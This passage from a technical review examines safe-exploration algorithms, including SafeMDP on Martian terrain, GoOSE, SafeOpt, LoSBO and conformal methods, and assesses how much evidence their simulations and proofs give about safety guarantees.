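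Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models are enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers. When its conditions hold, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ is for the confidence intervals and the other for the chance that no sampled model is close enough to the truth.

This is a weaker kind of safety than the other methods provide, because a limit on the expected total cost still allows occasional crashes. The method also needs someone to reset the system between episodes. Vignola and colleagues name both as problems for future work.

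*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends policy certification to systems such as language models, which developers train on people's judgments of their responses. Raters answer yes or no to whether a response is harmless enough. The algorithm converts the share of yes answers into an estimate of the policy's constraint margin, the amount by which its average harmlessness exceeds the required level, and subtracts an allowance for noise. It then limits each change to the policy so that no margin can shrink by more than half. It also has to try slightly altered policies to find a direction for improvement. With probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy it uses in T updates, including the altered ones, meets every constraint. The algorithm must start from a policy known to meet every constraint with some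 room to spare, and it must be given the relationship between a response's harmlessness and the chance of a yes. The number of judgments required is also a serious obstacle. Its leading term grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the target accuracy for the final policy, so halving ε takes about 256 times as many judgments. The language-model experiment used simulated raters. As with the sampled models, the constraint applies to an average, so a certified policy may still give a harmful response to some prompts.

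## Simulations: exploring terrain whose dangers the experimenter knows

The multipliers in the safety proofs are often too large to use, so researchers also test their algorithms in simulation, usually with much smaller multipliers. The experimenter knows the true safety function but hides it from the agent, and can therefore count every unsafe action the agent takes and every safe state it fails to certify. On a real planet, nobody would know whether a rover that turned back from a slope could have climbed it.

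According to SafeMDP's *API Documentation*, the released code has one function that computes the safe set from perfect knowledge of the map and another that adds the conditions of reachability and returnability. Together they give every state that a rover with perfect knowledge could safely visit and leave again. Experimenters can compare these states with the ones the agent found.

Even when the terrain is real, the experimenter generates the noise and decides how the agent moves. The agent's model of the noise and motion is usually right because the experimenter made it so, and a simulation can't show whether it would be right outside the simulation.

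### SafeMDP on a map of Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model made from satellite images of Mars. The map covers 120 by 70 metres, divided into 8,400 one-metre squares with 33,220 possible steps between neighbours. The rover starts on fairly flat ground at the top centre. A hill it cannot climb is in the top right corner, and a crater it could enter but never leave is in the bottom right. A good explorer should cover the flat ground and avoid both.

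Moldovan and Abbeel also tested their 2012 method on Martian terrain, and found that it explored better than classical methods. Their squares were 20 metres wide, so each covered as much ground as 400 of SafeMDP's. Turchetta and colleagues write that, unlike in the earlier work, they did not need to thin out or smooth the data, because a Gaussian process allows for noise.

These simulations use the slope threshold introduced earlier (25 degrees, or a rise of 47 centimetres per step) and the same Matérn kernel and noise level. The accuracy ε is 15 centimetres, twice the standard deviation of the noise. Each algorithm ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe action. At one measurement per round, a full run gave one for every 16 squares, so the rover had to judge most steps from measurements taken elsewhere.

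SafeMDP attempted no unsafe action and explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. It stayed out of the crater, but also failed to certify some safe steps near the edge, where the model would have needed more data. Four simpler strategies did worse:

| Strategy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Measure the most uncertain certified step, whether or not it could expand the safe set | Stayed safe, but explored only a small part of the area in 525 rounds |
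| Check the threshold but not returnability | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Ignore the threshold and measure the most uncertain step anywhere | Crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe step |
| Move at random | Attempted an unsafe step after some exploration |

The strategy that ignores the threshold still checks whether the rover can return. But the transition rule assumes Mars is flat, so under that rule the rover can return from anywhere, including the crater.

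On this map, each part of SafeMDP was needed. A conference reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper also observed that the experiments showed the importance of the method's parts, but criticized them for not comparing the method with any reasonable competitor.

### Which confidence multiplier did the rover use?

The rover certified each step directly from its Gaussian process interval, with a constant multiplier instead of the theorem's growing one. It used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders.

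The theorem's multiplier would have kept the rover from moving at all. For a single height reading on this terrain, with δ = 0.05 and the term for B left out, SafeMDP's formula gives a multiplier of about 200. At that value, the rover could certify a step on flat ground only if it knew the height difference with a standard deviation of less than 2.4 millimetres. Under this kernel, even if the rover knew all the terrain behind it exactly, the next square's height would still be uncertain by more than 2 centimetres.

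The size of the constant is less clear than it looks. The figure of 1.41 follows from the notation of Turchetta and colleagues, who write the interval with √β and set β to 2. If the program multiplied the standard deviation by 2 instead, the rover was more cautious than the paper's notation implies:

| Multiplier | Largest standard deviation at which the rover certifies a flat step | Chance that a step exactly on the borderline is unsafe |
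|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 33 cm | 7.9% |
| 2 | 23 cm | 2.3% |

The documentation lists an argument called beta but does not define it, so it does not settle the question. Readers who need the exact figure can check the program for the Mars runs, which is public in the SafeMDP repository.

In the GoOSE paper, Turchetta and colleagues set the constant to 3 and attribute the choice to the SafeMDP paper, which gives 2. They also define the interval with β but state their theorem with √β, so it is unclear whether the multiplier is 3 or √3. A borderline state has a 0.13% chance of being unsafe if the multiplier is 3, and a 4.2% chance if it is √3.

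### What a run without failures can show

One safe run is weak evidence about an algorithm's failure probability. If the algorithm fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all without failure | Failure probability that the runs cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
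| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1% |

SafeMDP's single run on Mars terrain, which had no failures, is therefore compatible with almost any failure probability. The run's many steps don't count as separate runs, because they share one terrain and one model, and an error in either would affect many steps at once. The guarantee also covers the run as a whole. A failure would have been more informative, since an algorithm with a 5% failure probability should rarely fail on its only run.

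The theorem applies to each fixed terrain separately and treats only the noise as random, so the direct test is to repeat the run on one map with fresh noise each time. One run on each of many maps measures the average failure probability over maps, which can hide frequent failures on a few of them. Suppose an algorithm fails half the time on 2 maps out of 100 and never on the others. It violates a 95% safety guarantee on those 2 maps, but its average failure probability is 1%, and one run on each map has a 25% chance of showing no failures.

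### Tuned kernel settings

Another reviewer asked where the length scale and noise level came from, given that the rover is not supposed to know the heights, and how sensitive safety was to these choices. In the published paper, Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that the map's one-metre resolution meant they had to tune the settings to get both safety and satisfactory exploration. They expect that more cautious settings would also work on a finer grid, where neighbouring squares would be more alike. They do not report how other settings affect safety.

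Tuning weakens the evidence if the experimenter chooses the settings using the same runs that later serve as the test. Suppose each of five candidate settings has only a 50% chance of a clean run. Someone who tries all five has a 97% chance of finding at least one that looks safe. Checking the choice would require a new map, or at least fresh noise.

In later work on GoOSE, Turchetta and colleagues began with a broad guess about Martian slopes, then fitted the kernel settings for each map to 1,000 noisy measurements at random locations. They suggest that a real mission could get these measurements from satellite images. Fitting the settings this way is more principled than tuning them by hand, but it uses nearly twice as many measurements as SafeMDP took in its whole Mars run. Some of the random locations may also be places a rover could not safely go. A mission without such images would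 need another way to choose the kernel settings.

In some tests of Safe Stochastic Explorer, Shinde and colleagues sampled the environment densely offline and chose the length scales that made the data most likely. These length scales were so short that the predictions became very uncertain a little way from any measurement, and the agent was too cautious. They then also tried slightly longer ones. So even experimenters with almost complete knowledge of the safety function had to use judgement in choosing a kernel for exploration.

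### GoOSE: fewer measurements on the way to a goal

GoOSE investigates a state's safety only when that helps the agent reach a goal. Turchetta and colleagues compared it with SafeMDP and with SafeExpOpt-MDP, a 2018 algorithm that the next part describes. The agent had to find a safe path from a starting point to a target.

The simulations used 800 synthetic worlds, 100 for each of eight sizes from 20 by 20 to 90 by 90 squares. The safety values came from a Gaussian process with mean 0.6 and variance 1, and steps with values below the threshold of 0 counted as unsafe, so about 27% of steps were unsafe on average. SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. Gaussian process models are designed for this kind of random terrain, so these worlds don't test what happens when the kernel is badly wrong.

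The Mars tests used 16 sites. Each map was a square with 100 to 150 tiles along each side, and each tile was 10 metres wide, so the maps were 1 to 1.5 kilometres across. Four pairs of start and target on each map gave 64 scenarios. The table gives the results as percentages of SafeMDP's figures, using geometric means:

| | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before finding the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
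| Cost of the exploration path | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per round | 37.8% | 518% |

SafeExpOpt-MDP travels far less than GoOSE because it is designed to keep its path short, while GoOSE is designed to save measurements. But SafeExpOpt-MDP is slow because it solves two planning problems in every round, and it isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could also travel less if it gave lower priority to states far from the agent.

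SafeMDP can't take a goal into account, so the comparison mostly measures how much having a goal helps. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* reports a similar benefit. Its algorithm, ASE, also steers exploration towards states that matter for its task, and in simulations it needed far fewer samples than existing methods.

The GoOSE experiments provide less evidence about safety than one might expect from their number. Turchetta and colleagues write that a constant of 3 "ensures safety in practice", but they do not report how many violations occurred. If all 800 synthetic runs had no violations, they would rule out an average failure probability above about 0.4%.

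The experiments also leave out one of the main hazards of the original Mars map, slopes that the rover could drive down but not climb. Such a slope made the crater in the SafeMDP experiment a trap. In the synthetic worlds, a step is equally safe in both directions, and the same is true in the Mars scenarios because they use the absolute steepness of the slope. In all 864 scenarios, an agent that has reached a place by safe steps can therefore always go back the way it came.

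### Exploring for a reward

A Mars rover that explored every safe square would waste time it needs for scientific work. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) introduced SafeExpOpt-MDP for an agent that knows neither the safety function nor the reward. The agent makes one plan that treats every uncertain state as safe and another that treats every uncertain state as unsafe. If the first plan's predicted reward is much higher than the second's, it is worth finding out whether the uncertain states are safe. The agent then uses both plans to choose among the states certified as safe, and the experiments gave the plans equal weight.

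Their tests also included the 2012 method, a comparison that two of SafeMDP's reviewers had found missing. The tests used 100 random grids of 30 by 30 squares, a 40 by 30 metre area of Mars like the one in the SafeMDP experiment, and a region 1.75 kilometres square around Holden Crater, a former candidate landing site for the Mars 2020 rover. In the Mars tests, the agent earned 1 for each step inside a region of scientific interest. Each cell below gives the reward and then the share of the map explored. Rewards for the random grids are scaled so that 1 is what an agent would earn if it knew everything in advance.

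| Method | Random grids | Small Mars area | Holden Crater |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774; 7.4% | 36; 5.3% | 67; 11.8% |
| 2012 method | 0.740; 8.6% | 29; 5.8% | 45; 12.9% |
| SafeMDP | 0.701; 10.6% | 5; 6.7% | 0; 15.3% |
| Safety known in advance | 0.841 | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known | 1 | 63 | 458 |

The reviewers had wanted to know whether SafeMDP explored more than the 2012 method, and it did in all three settings. Its rewards were low, as expected, because it is not designed to earn them. The reviewers had also asked how much computing time SafeMDP saves in return for any loss of performance, but Wachi and colleagues do not report computing times. They also changed the 2012 method slightly by giving all the algorithms the same rule for exploring rewards.

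SafeExpOpt-MDP's lead over the 2012 method on the random grids is small, at 0.034. The rewards varied between grids, with spreads of 0.183 and 0.213. If these are standard deviations, the lead is only slightly more than one standard error. The lead is larger on Mars, but each figure there comes from a single scenario.

The last two rows of the table separate the effect of not knowing what is safe from the effect of not knowing where the reward is. At Holden Crater, an agent that knows everything collects a reward of 458, compared with 78 for one that knows only the safety function and 67 for one that knows neither. Caution therefore accounts for very little of the loss. The rover spends most of its time wandering at random over safe, unrewarding ground until it comes across the region of interest.

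Wachi and colleagues chose their kernel settings by trial and error, and for Mars they used values close to SafeMDP's. They report that the rover at Holden Crater crossed no slope steeper than 25 degrees, but they do not give violation rates for the 100 random grids, where those rates would have been most informative.

SNO-MDP, the algorithm in Wachi and Sui's *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), first expands the certified safe set and then looks for reward inside it. Expanding the set as far as possible could take a long time, so Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping early. The agent assumes the lowest plausible reward for every certified state and the highest plausible reward for every state that might still turn out to be safe. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the certified set, expanding the set further would gain little,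 so the agent stops expanding it. They prove that the final policy is still close to the best one. A more practical version also considers how likely each uncertain state is to be safe, which gives up the guarantee about reward but does not affect safety.

The synthetic test uses random grids of 20 by 20 squares, in which height represents safety and colour represents reward. The agent observes the safety values of its own square and the neighbouring ones, so it can measure a square before entering it. This makes the task much easier than SafeMDP's.

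### Counting violations when movement is random

Unlike most of the earlier tests, those of Safe Stochastic Explorer by Shinde and colleagues include violation rates over dozens or hundreds of runs. A simulated ground robot had to reach a goal on each of eight maps with hazards such as craters or quicksand. Shinde and colleagues compared their method with a version of GoOSE that plans as if movement were deterministic, but they let it check the next intended state before each step and change its plan if that state looked unsafe.

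In the discrete test, the robot moved to the intended square with 35% probability and otherwise slid to one of the two squares diagonally beside it. In the continuous test, each step was half a unit long, plus random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.32 units in each direction. In both tests, the agent assumed almost exactly the right amount of randomness.

Some versions of the algorithms also loosened the safety requirement. Whenever the agent found nothing left to explore, it reduced the confidence multiplier by 1%, down to a minimum of 1.45. At that minimum, a borderline state has a 7.4% chance of being unsafe if the model is right.

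| Test | Algorithm | Reached the goal | Violated the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, 80 runs | GoOSE | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | GoOSE, falling multiplier | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, falling multiplier | 88.5% | 9.9% |

The differences from GoOSE are far too large to be due to chance. They confirm that a rule for safe movement must allow for random outcomes, as the proofs implied. They are not evidence against GoOSE on the problems it was designed for, where each action has a known result.

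The discrete test had no failures in 80 runs, which rules out an average failure probability above 3.7%. But the runs used only eight maps, with the same algorithm and kernel settings throughout. As a sample of possible maps, eight maps without a failure rule out only the possibility that more than about 31% of similar maps would cause one.

In the continuous test, Safe Stochastic Explorer violated the limit in 29 of 425 runs, so its true violation rate on these maps is probably between 5% and 10%. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations and unsuccessful runs mainly to kernel settings that did not suit the maps. The continuous version also offers weaker protection than the discrete one because it does not require a safe way back.

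Comparing a fixed multiplier with a falling one measures the effects of caution in a way that proofs can't. With the fixed multiplier, 97 runs ended with the robot neither at the goal nor in violation. With the falling multiplier, 7 did. Of the 90 additional runs that reached either outcome, 77 ended at the goal and 13 in a violation, so the robot gained about six successes for every additional failure. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure. It might be acceptable for a cheap robot in a warehouse, but hardly for the only rover on a planet.

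Shinde and colleagues also varied the randomness and used three sets of kernel settings. As movement became less predictable, violations increased more slowly for Safe Stochastic Explorer than for GoOSE. With the fixed multiplier, it also became so cautious that it reached the goal less often.

The last simulation is closer to a household task: a robot arm has to cross a table by pushing past containers that look identical but differ in weight and balance, without tipping any of them by more than about 18 degrees. A physics simulator determines how the containers move, so here the agent has to use an assumed value for the randomness of its movements instead of the true one. In 55 runs over 11 arrangements, the GoOSE version reached the other side 36% of the time and tipped a container too far 51% of the time. Safe Stochastic Explorer succeeded in 82% of runs and violated the tipping limit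 twice. When it assumed slightly more randomness, it succeeded in 76% and never violated the limit.

Shinde and colleagues conclude that assuming more randomness improves safety but makes exploration more cautious. That is plausible, but 2 violations against 0 is weak evidence for it. If both settings were equally safe and 2 violations occurred in the 110 runs, both violations would fall under the first setting about a quarter of the time.

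## Repeated-run tests: does the stated confidence hold?

In simulation, it is practical to test a safety guarantee directly by running the algorithm many times on one fixed function, with fresh noise each time. Fiedler and colleagues did this for SafeOpt in 2024. The stated confidence held easily when they used a valid multiplier and the true RKHS norm, but on some functions it failed badly when either was wrong.

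### Ten thousand runs on each function

They first tested the intervals without exploration. They generated 100 random functions on the range from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10 under a squared-exponential kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 readings at random points between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the whole function lay within two posterior standard deviations of the prediction. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function failed this check.

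The results varied widely across functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. With a mean of 2,727, the largest possible standard deviation is 4,453, which would require every function to fail either always or never. Most functions must therefore have been close to one of these extremes. A likely reason is that the readings covered only a quarter of the range. Far from any reading, the band runs from −2 to 2, so a function that goes beyond 2 there fails with every data set. The 27% figure thus partly reflects extrapolation over long distances, which a safe explorer avoids.

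The second test ran SafeOpt on 100 functions. For each one, Fiedler and colleagues set the threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe, and gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope. Each function had 10,000 runs of 20 measurements, each run beginning from a safe start. One version of SafeOpt fixed the multiplier at 2. Three others computed it from the determinant formula with δ = 0.01 and an assumed norm B of 2.5, 10 or 20; the correct norm is 10. The last column shows Lipschitz-only safe optimization, the fix they propose. Final performance is the distance above the threshold of the option the model ranks best, as a share of the highest value possible.

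| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (true) | B = 20 | Lipschitz-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe choice, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with an unsafe choice, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never started exploring | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

With the multiplier fixed at 2, SafeOpt made an unsafe choice in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. With the norm understated at 2.5, the worst count was 1,338. The paper's text presents both counts as results for a single function, but its table shows that they are the worst among 100 functions, and the averages are far lower.

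The worst case is still the right one to compare with the guarantee, because the guarantee limits the failure rate to 1% for every function that meets the assumptions. With B = 2.5, SafeOpt's failure rate on the worst function was 13 times that limit, although the average was 0.86%.

With the true norm, there were no unsafe choices. Zero failures in 10,000 runs rule out a failure probability above about 0.03% on any one function, compared with the 1% the user had agreed to accept. The valid multiplier is therefore much more cautious than necessary for functions like these.

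### How far the results apply to SafeMDP

SafeMDP uses the same intervals, and its safety proof holds only if they are valid. Fiedler and colleagues list it among the algorithms whose implementations fixed the multiplier at 2 (1.41 in SafeMDP's own notation). Moving through an environment doesn't make an invalid interval valid, so a fixed multiplier gives SafeMDP no guarantee either.

The failure rates do not carry over to Mars. One reason to expect fewer failures there is that the test functions were extreme. A function with norm 10 can reach a value of 10, while the Gaussian process has a standard deviation of 1. Under that process, the probability of a value beyond ±4 at any given point is about one in 16,000. Turchetta and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 10 metres for the heights, so an equally unlikely height would be 40 metres above or below the average, on a map only 120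 metres long. A sharp crater rim could still make the norm large without any extreme height.

Other differences, though, put the rover at more risk. In the SafeOpt tests, the algorithm certified new options through the Lipschitz constant, which adds a margin for distance, whereas the rover certified steps directly from their intervals. The rover also took 525 measurements instead of 20 and crossed many squares between them, relying on an interval for each crossing. An error about the route home could also trap the rover, even if every square it had entered so far was safe.

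Without repeated runs on the Mars map, we can't tell whether SafeMDP's failure rate there would be above or below 4%.

### Why the norm is hard to bound

A valid multiplier needs an upper bound on the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from realistic engineering knowledge except in trivial cases. There are many formulas for the norm, but most require the function itself, and those that use only its values at a finite set of points give lower bounds. The smoothest curve through exact readings can never have a larger norm than the true function, which may contain a narrow spike between two readings.

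Another formula describes the norm as a kind of energy. It splits the function into waves of different lengths and penalises the short ones. This gives a good intuition for what the norm measures, but the penalty can be so steep that the intuition does not lead to a usable number. Consider a long, regular ripple of fixed height under the squared-exponential kernel exp(−d²/ℓ²). A ripple of wavelength w contributes to the norm in proportion to

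exp(π²ℓ²/(2w²))

Shortening the ripple's wavelength from ℓ to ℓ/2 multiplies its norm by about 2.7 million but only doubles its steepest slope, which determines the Lipschitz constant. An engineer who is unsure about the finest detail of a function by a factor of two may therefore be unsure about its norm by a factor of millions. With the rover's Matérn kernel, halving the wavelength multiplies the norm by at most about 11.

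The same steepness makes the norm sensitive to the kernel. If the assumed length scale is too long, the function's norm under that kernel may be very large or infinite, even if it is modest under the right one. In Fiedler and colleagues' tests, overestimating the length scale fourfold led to unsafe choices, but using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale barely affected performance.

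Choosing a very large B to be safe does not solve the problem, as the row for runs that never started shows. In these tests, the standard deviation at a point is about 0.1 after one reading. With B = 20 the multiplier is above 20, so the lower bound is more than 2 units below the estimate, and more than 1 unit below even after four readings. Unless the starting point is far above the threshold, the algorithm cannot certify any other point. About 68% of runs never started with a B only twice the true value, and 30% never started even with the correct B. An engineer who cannot estimate the norm also cannot tell whether a given B is twice the true value or a thousand times it.

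### Certifying with a slope limit and a noise limit

Lipschitz-only safe optimization, or LoSBO, removes the norm from the safety rule. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant L and a known limit E on the noise in a reading. After a reading y at a state s′, the algorithm certifies every state s for which

y − E − L · d(s′, s) ≥ h

The reading is y = r(s′) + ω with ω at most E, so r(s′) is at least y − E. Between s′ and s, r can fall by at most L · d(s′, s), so r(s) is at least y − E − L · d(s′, s), which is at least h. If the limits E and L are both correct, every choice is certain to be safe, however long the run.

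LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to decide which certified state to measure next. A wrong kernel or multiplier can waste measurements, but it cannot cause an unsafe choice. The user can therefore tune both freely, even during a run.

Fiedler and colleagues point out that the argument still holds if the noise limit varies from place to place, or if L · d is replaced by any known limit on how far the function can fall over a given distance. For ground strewn with small rocks, for instance, an engineer might allow for a drop of 30 centimetres within the first metre and only a gentle slope beyond that.

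The drawback is that the rule uses each reading separately and never averages them. In the corridor used earlier, state 4 has a true value of 1.1, state 5 is one unit away, and the noise is +0.5 or −0.5. With E = 0.5 and L = 1, a single reading of 1.6 at state 4 certifies state 5, and half of all readings there are 1.6. SafeMDP needed about 100 readings for the same step. But if the engineer only knows that the noise is below 0.7 and sets E to that, even 1.6, the highest possible reading, gives 1.6 − 0.7 − 1 = −0.1, so state 5 is never certified.

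This example also shows why LoSBO loses SafeOpt's exploration guarantee. SafeOpt uses the same interval to choose where to measure and what to certify, so once the interval at an expander is narrow enough, its lower bound must certify the next state. In LoSBO, the interval at state 4 can shrink to almost nothing without certifying state 5. Fiedler and colleagues could not adapt SafeOpt's proof to LoSBO. They suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, although they found none in their experiments.

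They also recommend a larger E than safety requires, up to twice the true limit. Near the threshold, a safe state can give a reading below h, which may lead an operator to stop the machine. Doubling E prevents these false alarms, but in the corridor it too would put state 5 out of reach.

The guarantee is no longer certain when the noise has no strict limit, as with Gaussian noise. Only errors that make a state look too safe are dangerous. If E is three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 500 readings has such an error larger than E is about 49%. At four standard deviations it is 1.6%, so a modest increase in E can give the user a probabilistic guarantee if the noise is Gaussian.

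The proof already rules out unsafe choices by LoSBO when L and E are correct, as they were in the tests, so its zero in the table is not evidence of safety. The experiments vary the kernel and its length scale, which cannot affect LoSBO's safety, but do not include an L or an E that is too small. The performance figures are more informative. LoSBO reached 90.9% of the possible improvement, compared with 82.5% for SafeOpt with the true norm, and it failed to start in only 0.018% of runs. Fiedler and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier of 2 that LoSBO uses to choose measurements, which would be recklessly optimistic if safety depended on it.

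A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids dividing the space into a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. The algorithm uses each reading to certify a ball around the measured point as safe, then searches each ball for the most promising next choice. It performed only slightly worse than LoSBO in one dimension, and the experiments also included standard test functions with up to ten dimensions.

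### Learning the norm from data

Another approach is to keep the norm and estimate it during the run. The norm of the Gaussian process prediction is the obvious estimate, but it approaches the true value from below, and underestimating is the dangerous kind of error.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) bounds the function's norm from the data. It generates many random functions that agree with the readings so far, up to noise, and takes the average of their norms plus a statistical margin as the bound. For one function with a true norm of 1, the bound was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The paper's theorem shows that the bound exceeds the true norm with a chosen probability, provided that the average norm over all such random functions also exceeds it. The theorem covers only the norm estimate, and the paper leaves a proof of safety to later work. In a demonstration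 on a function with norm 2, SafeOpt made unsafe choices when it assumed a norm of 0.4. PACSBO began with similarly optimistic settings, corrected them from the data and stayed safe.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) gives that proof for the successor method. The method draws 1,000 random functions, discards nearly 80 with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as its bound. A second estimate, from a neural network, can only raise this bound. With the experiments' settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that the whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the norm estimate.

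The theorem assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* acknowledges that this imposes a prior on the function and amounts to a Bayesian setting. The resulting guarantee is about terrains that resemble the generated ones, not this particular terrain.

The method underestimated the norm for two of 200 test functions with norms between 1 and 10, while the guarantee allowed about 20. The test functions were generated in much the same way as the random functions, so this checks the statistics more than the assumption. In a comparison on a function with norm 5, SafeOpt failed to find the best option in time when it assumed a norm of 25, and made unsafe choices when it assumed 1. The learned bound avoided both problems. The method also stayed safe in six simulated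 control tasks and later on a real pendulum. In one of the simulated tasks, SafeOpt crashed a lunar lander when its assumed norm was too small.

Both methods can also estimate a separate norm for the area around the readings. This speeds up exploration, because functions are often roughest in the unsafe regions that the agent never visits. But the next state to certify is always at the edge of what the agent knows, where data are scarcest and the function may start to get rougher.

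### Accepting a chosen share of unsafe trials

If an occasional unsafe trial is tolerable, the algorithm needs no assumptions about the safety function. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) lets the user choose the largest acceptable share α of unsafe trials. The method uses conformal prediction, which corrects a model's stated uncertainty by checking how often the model has been wrong.

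The algorithm keeps a counter. After each trial it adds

η(e − a)

where e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, a is a number slightly below α, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The counter determines the multiplier. At 0 or below, β is 0, and the algorithm may try anything with a predicted value above the threshold. At 1 or above, β is infinite and only the seed set is available. In between, β is the multiplier whose usual normal interval has that probability, so a counter of 0.95 gives 1.96.

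Suppose the algorithm has 50 trials, α is 0.3 and η is 2, so a is about 0.28 if the counter starts at 0. An unsafe trial raises the counter from 0 to 1.45, and the next trial must come from the seed set. If that trial and those after it are safe, the multiplier goes to 1.64, then 0.45, then back to 0. The algorithm thus gradually uses up the 15 unsafe trials it is allowed.

The proof does not depend on the shape of the safety function. Trials from the seed set are always safe, so an unsafe trial can occur only while the counter is below 1, and it can raise the counter to at most 1 + η(1 − a). Because the counter measures how far the number of unsafe trials exceeds its target, this bound also limits the excess, and the gap between a and α is large enough to cover it.

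Noise can make an unsafe trial look safe, so the algorithm treats every reading below a positive margin as unsafe. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − δ instead of with certainty. Setting the margin requires a bound on how often the noise exceeds any given size, or noise samples to estimate one from. With Gaussian noise, 25 trials and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

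Zhang and colleagues compared the conformal method with SafeOpt on a synthetic function, using the correct kernel and one with a length scale three times too long. In the noise-free tests, SafeOpt made no unsafe choices when the kernel was correct and B was at least the true norm. With the wrong kernel, it exceeded the allowed share of unsafe choices, while the conformal method stayed within it. In the noisy tests, they set SafeOpt's B to ten times the norm under the correct kernel. With the wrong kernel, even this B was large enough only when the noise was strong, since more noise makes SafeOpt more cautious. The conformal method met its target at every noise level, over 10,000 repetitions.

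The method suits a company that recommends films or a laboratory that can tolerate some failed samples. It does not suit the rover, because the proof relies on a return to the seed set after an unsafe trial, and a rover that has tipped over cannot go back.

### Noise with heavy tails

The standard multipliers do not cover noise in which very large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, as can happen with radar measurements and network delays. The size of the noise may also depend on the state, and a single number R can then cover every state only if it is set for the worst case.

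*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) requires only that a computer can generate samples of the noise. For each reading, the algorithm draws a set of samples and uses the largest absolute value among them as a bound on that reading's error. With the settings used in the experiments, it draws 71 samples for the first reading and 171 for the 200th. The multiplier is the norm B plus a term that combines the bounds for all the readings, so users must still know B.

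This approach loses most of the benefit of averaging. For t readings of one state, the noise part of the multiplier grows roughly as √t while the standard deviation shrinks as 1/√t, so their product stays about the same. The interval therefore never gets narrower than roughly the noise bound on either side, which for Gaussian noise is 2.5 to 3 times the noise's standard deviation.

The proof also has a weak step. It bounds each error with probability 90% and then treats the bounds as holding for all readings together, which does not establish the theorem's 90% confidence for a whole run. If 20 independent bounds each held with probability 90%, all of them would hold only about 12% of the time. The actual confidence for a run is higher than that, because a new error exceeds the largest of 71 samples only about once in 72 readings, and because one large error matters little if the others are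 well within their bounds.

With uniform noise, the method performed about as well as the standard one in an illustrative run. With heavy-tailed noise that grew with the chosen setting, it stayed safe while the standard method made an unsafe choice. This second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because Tokmak and colleagues gave the standard method a noise size R of 0.00001, when the actual noise at a setting of 1 had a standard deviation of about 0.22. With a noise level 20,000 times too small, the standard method would probably fail under Gaussian noise too.

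### Sampling whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sampling idea to the safety function itself and needs neither B nor L. The user describes the function as a weighted sum of chosen building blocks with random weights. The algorithm draws many such functions, adjusts each to fit the readings, and uses the lowest and highest sampled values at each point as the ends of the interval. If the building blocks include step functions, the sampled functions can jump, which neither a finite Lipschitz constant nor a continuous kernel allows on a continuous domain.

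The guarantee requires the true function to be drawn from the same distribution as the samples. This is a strong condition, because the distribution must be right both before and after it is adjusted to the readings. Tokmak and colleagues note that their adjustment generally differs from the one Bayes' rule would give, and they treat the adjusted distribution as a separate modelling assumption.

The method also requires many samples. With 1,000 candidate settings and one safety function, it needs about 21,000 sampled functions at every step to give 99.9% confidence that the interval contains the whole function with probability 90%. This number grows in proportion to the number of settings and roughly in inverse proportion to the allowed failure probability. The theorem covers each step separately, so a guarantee for the whole run would need even more samples.

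### Is a Lipschitz constant any easier to know?

LoSBO's reliability depends on its choice of L, so the objection that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm applies again. Methods for estimating L from data exist, but Fiedler and colleagues reject them for this purpose because the agent would need L before it could safely collect the data.

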